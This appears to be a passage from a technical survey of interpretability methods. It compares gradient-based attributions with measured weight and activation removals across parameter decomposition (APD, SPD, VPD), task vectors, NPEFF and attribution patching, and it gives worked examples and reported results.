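attribution of P = √(average over outputs of (slope of the output along P at W)²)

Removing P is a move of −1, so the size of each slope is the gradient's prediction of how far that output will move. APD keeps the k components with the largest attributions, pooled over a batch of inputs, and sets the rest to zero. It then runs the network again with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

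The second run actually removes components, but they are chosen using the gradient. The idealised pentagon from earlier shows how this can go wrong. When features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, they suppress each other's outputs, but output 2, which lies between them, receives a little from both and comes on at 0.27. Only output 2 has a nonzero slope. With one component per feature, and the same weights for encoding and decoding, component 2 gets an attribution of 0.28 even though feature 2 is absent from the input, while components 1 and 3 get 0.14 each. This ranking is the wrong way round, because removing component 2 changes the outputs by a root-mean-square of only 0.12, while removing component 1 or 3 lets the other feature's output come on and changes them by 0.31.

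APD recovered the five components of a trained pentagon, but the result was very brittle. APD also had to compute the attributions from the learned components instead of the original network, an adjustment that didn't help elsewhere. The paper suggests that interference between the features may have caused these problems. APD was more reliable on a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

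Another test used a network with only 50 hidden units that computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. The researchers removed half of the components at random. The error usually stayed low if the components for the active inputs were kept, and rose sharply if they were removed. But some components also carried part of a second computation, so removing them raised the error on inputs where they should have been inactive.

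APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* names APD's first-order attributions as one possible reason, and suggests replacing them with slopes averaged along a path or with learned masks.

### Random removals and causal importance

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, uses learned masks. It splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's full-size components. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for computations in superposition. Researchers can group subcomponents into larger components afterwards.

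SPD replaces the attribution with a causal importance, g, a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 0.95, removing up to 5% should be harmless, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay whole. Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains small auxiliary networks to predict it from how strongly the input activates each subcomponent.

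At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

and penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original. Another penalty pushes every g towards zero. The importance should therefore stay high only where removal would change the output.

Suppose two subcomponents both have g = 0 on some input. Their possible masks fill a square, with the trained network at the corner (1, 1) and the network without either subcomponent at (0, 0). A gradient describes the slopes at (1, 1). APD's second run tests only (0, 0), and an L3D intervention follows a single line through parameter space. SPD requires the same output everywhere in the square and tests this at random points. With a thousand such subcomponents, the possible masks fill a thousand-dimensional box.

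In the pentagon with features 1 and 3 active, multiplying component 1 by m turns on output 3 when m is below 0.80, although the gradient predicts no change. If SPD had set g to 0 for this component, four out of five random masks would turn on output 3 and reveal the mistake.

The masks only weaken subcomponents, so they don't test the effect of strengthening one, which is where the pentagon's leaks between neighbouring features appeared. SPD still trains by gradient descent, but it uses the gradient only to choose the next small adjustment, and the next masked run measures the effect of removal again.

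Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subcomponents with the true weight vectors in the two superposition models. A length ratio of 1 means the learned vectors are as long as the true ones.

| Model | APD, cosine | APD, length ratio | SPD, cosine | SPD, length ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

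SPD also succeeded on models where APD had failed, such as the pentagon model with an extra middle layer that passes its two numbers on unchanged. SPD found the five feature vectors and two subcomponents for the extra layer, the fewest that can make it up. It also succeeded on a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 hidden units, though results on the multilayer networks varied with the random seed.

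For the network with 50 hidden units, APD split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found that these weights act as a single block that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k.

These results don't isolate the effect of dropping gradient attributions, because SPD also dropped k and the penalty on complex components, and it lets every subcomponent learn from every input. Bushnaq and colleagues list all of these changes as likely reasons for SPD's greater stability. They trace APD's short vectors, the clearest difference in the table, to the complexity penalty. A cleaner experiment would replace only APD's attributions with measured removals. The pentagon's five components have just 32 combinations of full removals, so this would take little compute.

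### Removals chosen to do damage

Random masks rarely land near the corners of the box. If ten subcomponents have g = 0, the chance that all ten masks land within 0.1 of a given corner is one in ten billion. A harmful combination of removals could therefore go undetected throughout a long training run.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for such combinations in a method called adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps SPD's random masks and also adjusts the values of r step by step in the direction that most increases the difference between the masked and original outputs. Each r stays between 0 and 1, so the search can remove only what the causal importances allow. The search uses gradients, but VPD measures the damage as a finite effect by running the masked network. A better search might find harmful combinations that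 this one misses.

Bushnaq and colleagues use two components that cancel to explain why the combinations matter. For illustration, suppose an output is 5, component A adds 3 to it and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output at 5, but removing only A lowers it to 2, and removing only B raises it to 8. A method that always removed the two together would classify both as unimportant. VPD requires the output to be preserved under every permitted combination of removals, so both components must have g = 1.

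Random masks would also detect this pair, since they shift the output by 1 on average, but an adversarial search finds the full shift of 3. The gradient correctly marks both A and B as important in this example, because the slopes along them are 3 and −3. A removal test at a single point, of the kind APD used, fails here. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had already ruled out cancelling components in its definition of an inactive component, but found the definition intractable to check.

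Redundant components cause the opposite problem. If either of two components is enough to hold an output steady, the gradient and single removals both miss them, as in the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues described. VPD has to mark one of them as important, but it can be either one. A low g therefore means that a component is not needed as long as the important ones stay, although it may still contribute to the output.

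Testing every combination also excludes decompositions unrelated to how the network works. For example, one could create a separate component for each training input, with weights chosen to give the right output on that input, then add a final component so that they all sum to W. Keeping only the component for a given input would reproduce its output perfectly, even though the components would amount to a lookup table. This decomposition would fail when combinations are tested, because adding any other component would generally ruin the output.

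### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with GeLU units and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices (an MLP is a block of hidden units) but not its token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. About 205 of these, or 2.1%, had a causal importance above zero at a typical position in a text.

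The loss in the next table is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Treatment of the subcomponents | Loss |
|---|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All kept whole | 2.72 |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 |
| All with g = 0 removed completely | 2.94 |
| Each multiplied by its own g | 2.99 |
| Only those with g above 0.5 kept | 3.02 |

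A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 12% on geometric average. Removing every subcomponent with g = 0, which is nearly 98% of the live ones at each position, lowers it by about 20%. This drop is modest for such a large intervention, but not negligible. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 2.94 after 12%.

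The adversarial search did far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's after searches of different lengths.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens. If the divergence is taken from the original predictions to the masked ones, as is usual, a model that gave every token equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps the masked model is much worse than that, so it must be giving almost no probability to some tokens that are likely under the original model. The search produced this result while masking each subcomponent only as far as its causal importance allowed.

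Supposedly unused components therefore stay unused under typical removals, but not under all of them. The random masks show that most points in the box are fairly safe, but the search found points where the model collapses. The worst-case divergence may be higher than the search found, since divergence was still rising at 320 steps. The model probably resists short searches partly because training ran a similar search with only a few steps at a time.

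### Is complete robustness the right target?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible removal. In a network with superposition, computations that an input doesn't need still add a little noise to the output. The noise mostly cancels, because some of it raises the output and some lowers it. But a search can remove everything that lowers the output and keep everything that raises it, so the many tiny effects add up. A strict test would then count nearly every unneeded computation as important.

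A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 10,000 idle subcomponents each push an output up or down at random by a small amount ε. Random masks typically shift the output by about 58ε, and removing everything typically shifts it by about 100ε. Removing only the 5,000 or so that push down raises it by about 5,000ε.

However, that calculation lets the search choose new masks for every position. To stop it from exploiting noise in this way, Bushnaq and colleagues made it use the same r for each subcomponent across a whole batch. The batch in the table has 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 65,536 positions. If the signs of the pushes are independent from one position to the next, a mask that lines them up at one position scrambles them at most others. A standard bound for large random matrices then limits the typical shift from any shared mask to about

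√10,000 × (1 + √(10,000/65,536)) × ε ≈ 139ε

This is only 2.4 times the shift from random masks. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so the divergence would rise about sixfold. Random masks, applied to random subsets of the weight matrices, gave a divergence of 0.24, so independent noise could raise it to about 1.4, while the search reached 25.3.

The argument is sound for a search that tailors its masks to each position, but it doesn't seem to justify dismissing the collapse at 160 steps. The search must have found either something that recurs across positions or small shifts that later layers amplify. This linear estimate ignores such amplification. A recurring effect needn't be large, because if each subcomponent pushed in the same direction at every position, a shared mask could again shift the output by 5,000ε. Applying the worst mask from one batch to fresh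 text would help settle this, since a systematic flaw should do damage there too. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone might want to delete a model's knowledge of biology, and the mask for doing so is unlikely to match the worst one a search can find. The standard is reasonable, but the random-mask results don't show that the language model meets it. Deleting a topic removes a group of related subcomponents completely and at every position, so their effects on other text may be less likely to cancel than those of random partial removals. The direct test would be to delete the subcomponents for one topic and measure the loss on text about other topics.

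### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed a subcomponent instead of removing it. This subcomponent is in the third of the model's four layers and responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". A rank-1 subcomponent consists of a read vector, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a write vector, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to that response. They replaced the write vector to make the model predict the token "o", completing every emoticon as a surprised face. The read vector's response to these opening characters is negative, so the new write vector points directly away from the direction that favours "o". Multiplying it by the negative response reverses it and pushes the output towards "o".

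This edit is selective in that it has no effect where the read vector's response is zero, however long the new write vector is. If the response is small but not zero, the unwanted effect on the layer's output grows in proportion to the write vector's length.

The edit raised the probability of "o" after the opening characters of emoticons. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon character, and on text throughout the dataset where the subcomponent was unimportant. They compared the edit with LoRA updates to the same weight matrix, trained to produce "o" and keep other predictions unchanged. An update trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but larger ones across the dataset. With 947 examples, the LoRA update had smaller side effects on both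 measures.

The hand edit is weak evidence that a large change along a decomposed direction can be fairly selective in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as "cherry picked", and they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. They didn't compare the size of the effect with a gradient's prediction, so the experiment tests only selectivity.

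### Where gradients remain

VPD measures removals to decide which subcomponents matter, but it returns to gradients to show how they influence one another. Bushnaq and colleagues draw interaction graphs in which the edge from subcomponent 1 to subcomponent 2 has the weight

(slope of 2's activation with respect to 1's) × (1's activation) × (1's causal importance)

Here, a subcomponent's activation is the response of its read vector. The product of the first two factors is the gradient-based estimate of how much subcomponent 1 contributes to the activation of subcomponent 2. The last factor removes edges from subcomponents that are unimportant on that input according to VPD.

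The estimate is better for some edges than for others, because subcomponents in the matrix that feeds an MLP's hidden units depend linearly on earlier ones, apart from a normalisation step, while those in the matrix that reads from the hidden units depend on earlier ones through GeLUs, which are nonlinear. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 2, and subcomponent 1 contributes +3 to it. Removing subcomponent 1 lowers the pre-activation to −1. The gradient predicts that the unit's output will fall by 3.26, but it falls by 2.11. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can give the wrong size for such effects, especially through saturated attention, and treat the graphs as a basic picture of how information flows.

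They checked parts of one graph by removing them. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the graph's attention-output subcomponents in the third layer lowered this to 0.02. Removing those in the fourth layer, except one that seems to act as a bias, lowered it only to 0.498.

They also removed two MLP subcomponents to which the graph gave large positive effects on ">". Removing one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Adding the two drops in probability would predict a negative probability for the joint removal. Adding the drops in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead predicts a probability of 0.048, very close to the measured value. At least for this pair, much of the apparent interaction came from measuring effects in probabilities.

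Bushnaq and colleagues found a smaller graph for the same prediction, with 14 subcomponents, by multiplying each subcomponent by its causal importance without testing other combinations of removals. With those masks, the model still predicted ">". The prediction failed completely when an adversarial search chose how much of the remaining subcomponents to remove.

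## Weight changes in trained networks

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effects of removing parts of a language model but didn't compare them with a gradient's prediction. Other researchers have made this comparison in trained networks by changing weights by a known amount and recording how much the output changed.

### One layer of a language model

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of weight changes of different sizes in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. For each of 100 factual prompts like "The capital of France is", they computed the gradient g of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10. They then moved those weights a distance η in the direction of g. The logit's slope in that direction is ‖g‖, so the predicted rise is η‖g‖. For each η, they fitted a straight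 line to the 100 pairs of predicted and actual changes.

| Step size η | Slope of actual on predicted change | R² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A slope of 0.89 means that when the prediction is one unit higher, the actual change is on average 0.89 units higher. R² is the share of the variation in the actual changes that the line accounts for. The weights move the same distance for all 100 facts, so the predictions differ only in the gradient's length, ‖g‖. R² therefore measures how consistently facts with longer gradients have larger actual changes.

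At a step of 0.01, the gradient overestimates the differences between facts by about a tenth, but R² is 0.98, so a single correction factor would fix most of the error. At 0.1, R² falls to 0.19, a correlation of 0.44, so no single factor would help, and the gradient no longer reliably predicts even which logits move most. The slope and R² don't measure errors shared by every fact. Both would be 1 even if every logit rose by exactly one unit less than predicted.

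The slope is about 1% below 1 at a step of 0.001 and 11% below at 0.01. Curvature should produce a tenfold increase, because the relative error it causes grows in proportion to the step. The same rule predicts a shortfall of about 110% at 0.1, but the measured shortfall is 79%, so higher-order terms matter at that step size. The slightly low slope at the smallest step probably comes from numerical rounding.

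### What a step size means

The figure of 0.01 applies only to this layer and this way of measuring distance. For example, two small networks can both compute uwx, one with u = w = 1 and the other with u = 0.1 and w = 10. They give the same output for every x, but their gradients with respect to u and w differ. With x = 1, a step of 0.1 along the normalised gradient raises the output by 0.146 in the first network and by 1.00 in the second. If the tolerance is 10%, the linear regime ends at a step of 0.28 in the first and at 100 in the second. In models like Qwen3, one could rescale two of the weight matrices in each MLP in the same way without changing any output.

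How much a step changes each weight also depends on the number of weights. A layer of Qwen3-4B has roughly 100 million weights, so a step of length 0.1 spread evenly over them would change each by only about 0.00001. Judging whether a step is large in practice requires knowing how far it moves the output. Chang and colleagues report how well the predictions fit but not how far the logits moved.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, measured the linear regime in a different way, by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They applied each random change δ with both signs and used the two resulting losses to split its effect into

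linear part = ½ [L(W + δ) − L(W − δ)]

curvature part = ½ [L(W + δ) + L(W − δ) − 2L(W)]

The linear and curvature parts add up exactly to the measured change in loss. The "linear" part also contains third-order and higher odd terms, which are small for small changes. The linear part dominated when the noise in each weight had a standard deviation σ of about 0.0001, and curvature dominated at larger σ.

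If the noise covers all of the model's roughly 500 million weights, its length is about 0.0001 × √500,000,000 ≈ 2.2, over twenty times the step at which the gradient's prediction stopped being accurate in Qwen3-4B. The models and outputs differ, and a dominant linear part is a looser standard than a slope near 1, but the direction of the change probably matters as well. A random change is spread over many directions that hardly affect the output, while a step along the gradient lies entirely in the direction that affects it most.

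For random noise, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove that the typical linear effect is σ‖g‖, however many weights there are. The average curvature effect is σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures along the individual weights. The two effects are equal when σ is 2‖g‖ divided by that sum, so the limit of the linear range depends on the slope as well as the curvature. It also depended on the task. Questions from the BoolQ and HellaSwag test sets had a usable linear range, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, downward curvature dominated at every scale.

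### Accurate prediction without selectivity

A weight change along the gradient may also affect outputs it was not meant to change, even where the gradient predicts accurately. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients for 410 facts with those for their negations, using prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", each scored on the answer "Paris". If a model handled negation consistently, raising the first score would lower the second, and the two gradients would point in opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was instead 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in the larger Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B.

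If the two gradients are equally long, a small step that raises the log probability of "Paris" by 1 after "is" also raises it by about 0.85 after "is not". The gradient correctly predicts this unwanted side effect. Chang and colleagues computed these gradients for the last block and the output weights, so the figures don't describe the layer-10 steps.

### Removing every connection in a fruit-fly model

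Steps along the gradient are also a favourable test because the slope is steepest in that direction, which makes the relative error smallest for a given amount of curvature. Interpretability researchers usually want to change a particular component, and the slope in that component's direction can be much shallower. They also tend to test only the components with high scores, so they don't count low-scoring components that have large effects.

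*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) avoided this problem by testing every component in a network small enough to allow it. The network, flyvis (Lappalainen et al., 2024), models the fruit fly's visual system and estimates the motion in a movie. It simulates about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types, with wiring taken from maps of real fly brains. In each of its 604 connection classes, a single trained weight scales all the connections from one cell type to another.

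Dhawan removed each class in turn from ten trained versions of the model and measured two responses. The first, M, is the motion that the model reports in the true direction of a moving striped pattern. The second comes from a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap as it moves, which makes the model report motion in the reverse direction. The effect of removing class j is

effect = (M of the intact model − M without j) / M of the intact model

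"Removing" a class can mean several things. One can set its current to zero, replace it with its average over other movies (the held-out mean), or replace it with the current from the model's other test movie (the counterfactual). Each needs its own gradient score. For a class with weight w, the predicted fall in M is

score for zero = w × (slope of M with respect to w)

score for a replacement = score for zero − (slope of M with respect to the incoming current) × (replacement current)

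The last product is a sum over all the receiving cells and moments. It accounts for the current that the replacement puts back.

Suppose M changes by 0.2 for each unit of current. Connection A carries a current of 10.5 in the test movie and 10 on average in the others, while connection B carries 2 in the test movie and 0 on average in the others. Setting A to zero lowers M by 2.1, and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.4. If each current is instead set to its held-out mean, A's falls only from 10.5 to 10, which lowers M by 0.1, while B's still falls from 2 to 0, which lowers M by 0.4. The order of importance reverses even though M is linear in both currents, with the same slope for each.

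Dhawan tested two kinds of score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the slope at the trained weights. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a path from the removed state to the trained one. The first three columns of the table show the method, the kind of removal the score was built for, and the kind Dhawan carried out.

| Method | Score built for | Actual removal | Spearman, moving pattern | Spearman, swapping pattern | AUROC | Precision at 20 |
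|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
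| EAP | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| EAP | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| EAP | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| EAP | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

The Spearman correlation compares the order of all 604 scores with the order of the measured effects. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the two responses, the correlation is 0.872 for EAP scores built for the held-out mean and 0.126 for scores built for zero, against the same measurements. Measurement noise can't explain the gap, since repeated runs of the removals agreed at 0.98 or better.

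AUROC is an easier test. It is the probability that a connection from the true top 20 scores higher than a randomly chosen connection from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The mismatched EAP score reaches 0.933, nearly as high as the matched score's 0.970. A connection that carries little current, or that barely affects the response, has a small effect under any kind of removal, so even the mismatched score can separate it from the important ones.

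The many connections with tiny effects don't fully explain the low Spearman values. Among the top 100 connections by measured effect, the correlation was still 0.132 for the mismatched score, against 0.783 for the matched one. Wrong signs may be part of the reason. If Dhawan ranked signed effects for Spearman but chose the top 20 by size, a score with roughly the right size and often the wrong sign would produce this pattern.

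With the right formula, the slope at the trained weights ranks the effects of complete removal well, even though removal is far from an infinitesimal change. This doesn't show that the predicted magnitudes are accurate, because the Spearman correlation would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too large.

IG does worse than EAP on this measure. The average slope along a path gives the exact effect of moving along that path, but the IG path scales all 604 weights together, while each test removes a single connection. This evidence suggests that the slope at the right starting point can predict the effect of a removal better than an average over a path that the test doesn't follow.

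Because Dhawan tested every connection, we can also count the ones gradient screening would have missed. Across ten models and two responses, the true top-20 lists have 400 entries in total. The matched EAP score left 72 of these (18%) outside its own top 40, and matched IG left out 127.

Even a perfect ranking of single connections would not identify a working circuit, because the effects of single removals, whether predicted or measured, leave out how connections act together. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero and checked whether the model still gave about the right motion on at least six of eight clips. Passing this test typically required 320 connections when they were ranked by their true single effects, and all 604 when they were ranked by EAP.

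### Task vectors

Another way to make a large change to a trained network is to reuse the weight changes from fine-tuning. If W is the pretrained model's weights, the task vector τ for a task is the fine-tuned weights minus W. Setting the weights to W + ατ applies the whole change when α = 1, half of it when α = 0.5, and a change in the opposite direction when α is negative. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed task vectors for CLIP on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images.

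To find out whether fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, they put the task vector into the gradient's prediction and used the result as a classifier:

linearised output = f(x; W) + τ · (gradient of f at W)

If the network were close to linear along τ, the linear approximation would classify images about as well as the fine-tuned network, but it did significantly worse at every model size. The paper then added up the task vectors for all eight tasks, scaled by one shared α, and measured average accuracy across the tasks in percent.

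| Model | Smallest CLIP | Middle size | Largest CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Task vectors added to the real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Same vectors in the linearised network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Linearised network fine-tuned directly | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

The gap between the second and third rows shows that the nonlinear part of each change still contributes when the changes are combined. The combined network keeps an average of 76.5% of the accuracy each task had after separate fine-tuning in the smallest model, and 88.8% in the largest. The tasks therefore interfere somewhat, but each vector acts mainly on its own task.

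Subtracting a vector also worked. In the smallest model, it cut average accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. The loss on the control was small partly because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose α so that the model kept at least 95% of its control accuracy, so the main result is how far target accuracy fell within that limit.

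### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain these results by a property they call weight disentanglement. A network has it, for a given set of task vectors, if its output can be written as

f(x; W + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + …

where each g is zero on inputs from outside its own task, and g₀ covers the inputs that belong to none of them. This is selectivity with tasks in place of single outputs. Nothing requires the g functions to be linear in α, so a network can be disentangled well outside the linear regime, as CLIP largely is.

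The disentanglement error adapted earlier for the squaring network measures departures from this ideal. In its original form, for two tasks, it is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ Pₓ[class at W + αₜτₜ ≠ class at W + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂]

The sum runs over t = 1 and 2, and Pₓ is the share of task t's inputs for which the two classes differ. If adding the second vector changes the predicted class for 10% of the first task's images, and adding the first vector changes it for 5% of the second task's images, then ξ = 0.15. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed ξ for α₁ and α₂ from −3 to 3. The region of low error around CLIP's pretrained weights was wider in larger models. T5-Base, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews and science questions, also had a region of low error around its pretrained weights.

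ξ is a fairly lenient measure because it counts only changes of class, so a vector could shift every score on another task's images without changing ξ. The tasks also differ greatly, and keeping satellite images separate from cars is presumably easier than separating two facts about the same city.

A linearised network isn't automatically disentangled either. Adding α₂τ₂ to its weights changes the output on an input x by α₂ times the slope along τ₂, regardless of τ₁. This leaves the outputs on the first task's inputs unchanged only if the slope is zero there.

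Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that started from random weights. The smallest linearised network reached 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but adding its eight task vectors gave 3.8%, below the untrained network's 5.3%. Although the model was exactly linear in its weights, its task vectors interfered badly. Staying in the linear regime is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for selectivity, and pretraining must contribute something other than linearity.

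When a linearised model is fine-tuned on one task, its output on a new input changes by a weighted sum of the tangent kernel values between that input and the training examples. If those values are near zero for another task's inputs, fine-tuning barely changes the model's outputs on them. In pretrained CLIP, the functions that the kernel uses to represent the satellite-image task had much larger magnitudes on satellite images than on images of cars. This difference was considerably smaller in randomly initialised CLIP.

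### Later tests of disentanglement

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the remaining interference. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) measured ξ in the middle-sized CLIP model and confirmed that linearised fine-tuning lowers it substantially. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning lowered ξ further, and it remained high mainly where α exceeds 1. When both tasks had the same α, which is how researchers usually combine them, ξ stayed close to zero. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that some interference remains even with linear fine-tuning, but that researchers can calculate it exactly in that case.

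Liu and colleagues connect disentanglement in task arithmetic to the angle between weight changes. They prove that when tasks rely on separate features, the tasks' weight vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Because separate features are hard to enforce directly, they encourage orthogonality during fine-tuning, which improved several task-arithmetic methods.

However, orthogonality at the starting point may not protect a task when the weights move far. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a small transformer of about 500,000 weights to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. For each task, they found the few directions that contained most of its gradients. The sets for different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average, where 1 means identical. Yet after 10,000 further training steps on one task alone, accuracy on the worst-affected other task fell by 0.56 to 0.95. This happened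 even for pairs of tasks whose overlap was below 0.10.

One reason may be that the gradient directions change as the weights move. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko retrained the network on all four tasks to recover a forgotten one, the overlap between that task's current and original gradient directions fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. They found a similar pattern in small GPT-2 models with low-rank additions to the weights. The gradient directions at the start contained about 15% of the eventual weight change in recovery, while the first ten steps of retraining contained 77%.

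L3D learns its subnetworks from gradients at a single parameter point. If the gradients rotate this quickly along a path, the directions L3D learns at W may not describe the network after a large change. But forgetting during training is a harsher test than an L3D intervention, because training can move the weights in any direction, while an intervention moves them along one chosen direction.

### Selective changes along learned directions

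Before L3D, researchers had tried moving the weights of trained language models along directions learned from gradients. Matena and Raffel (2023) introduced a method for this called NPEFF in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. The results below come from a later revision of the paper, which uses SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights.

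NPEFF starts from the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after a weight change. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the start, so the first useful term is the second-order one. For a move of δ along a direction v, it is

KL divergence ≈ (δ²/2) × average over answers y of (slope of log p(y|x) along v)²

where p(y|x) is the model's probability for answer y on input x, and the average weights each answer by that probability. A table called the per-example Fisher matrix holds the information needed to compute this for any v. NPEFF approximates each input's matrix as a sum of a few shared components, each with a non-negative weight. Every component corresponds to one direction in the space of weights, and the inputs that give it the largest weights usually have something in common. One component's top inputs, for instance, all ask in which year a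 famous person died.

Storing these directions at full size would take too much memory, so Matena and Raffel compressed the gradients by random projection and later reconstructed each direction from its compressed form. They also removed from each direction most of what it shared with other components. They then moved the weights a distance of 20 forward and backward along it and kept whichever move gave the better result. Selectivity here is the average KL divergence on the component's 16 top inputs divided by the average on random inputs.

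| Method | Film reviews | Question topics | Customer requests | Trivia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF with one gradient per input | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Clusters of gradients | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Main directions of gradient variation | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

Using only the gradient for the model's most likely answer (second row) is slightly more selective on all four tasks. Matena and Raffel suggest that this favours components that dominate the model's top prediction, so that disturbing them does more damage. General fragility of the top inputs doesn't explain the high ratios, because their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than those of random inputs, so a typical change to the weights should affect them a little less.

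In the small-change formula, δ² cancels out of the ratio, so the formula predicts the same selectivity at any small distance. A distance of 20 is probably not small. It is about nine times the total length of the noise at which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a mostly linear response in a somewhat larger model, although directions that concentrate on fewer weights may behave differently from noise. If the move did leave the linear regime, the directions remained selective beyond it, as CLIP's task vectors did. Matena and Raffel report ratios without comparing the measured divergences with the formula, so the experiment can't show whether the formula still predicted the size of the divergences at that distance.

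## Swapping activations in language models

Researchers can test gradient predictions in the same way by changing activations instead of weights. In activation patching, they run a language model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how much the output changes. In *AtP*, for example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) paired a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. If copying a component's activation from the Beijing prompt makes "Spain" less likely, the model was using that component to produce the answer.

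### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the second, and M the output measure. Activation patching measures the finite effect, and attribution patching estimates it from the gradient:

activation patching = M(a + δ) − M(a)

attribution patching = δ · (slope of M at a)

This is the calculation used earlier for weights, except that the two prompts now determine δ, so the researcher can't keep it small.

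Swapping an activation changes no weights, so products of weight changes no longer cause errors, but later layers can still multiply the change in the activation, δ, by itself. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, so if a patched activation feeds both a query and a key, their product contains a δ² term.

Attribution patching scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Directly testing the neurons of the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt would take about 2.7 billion runs.

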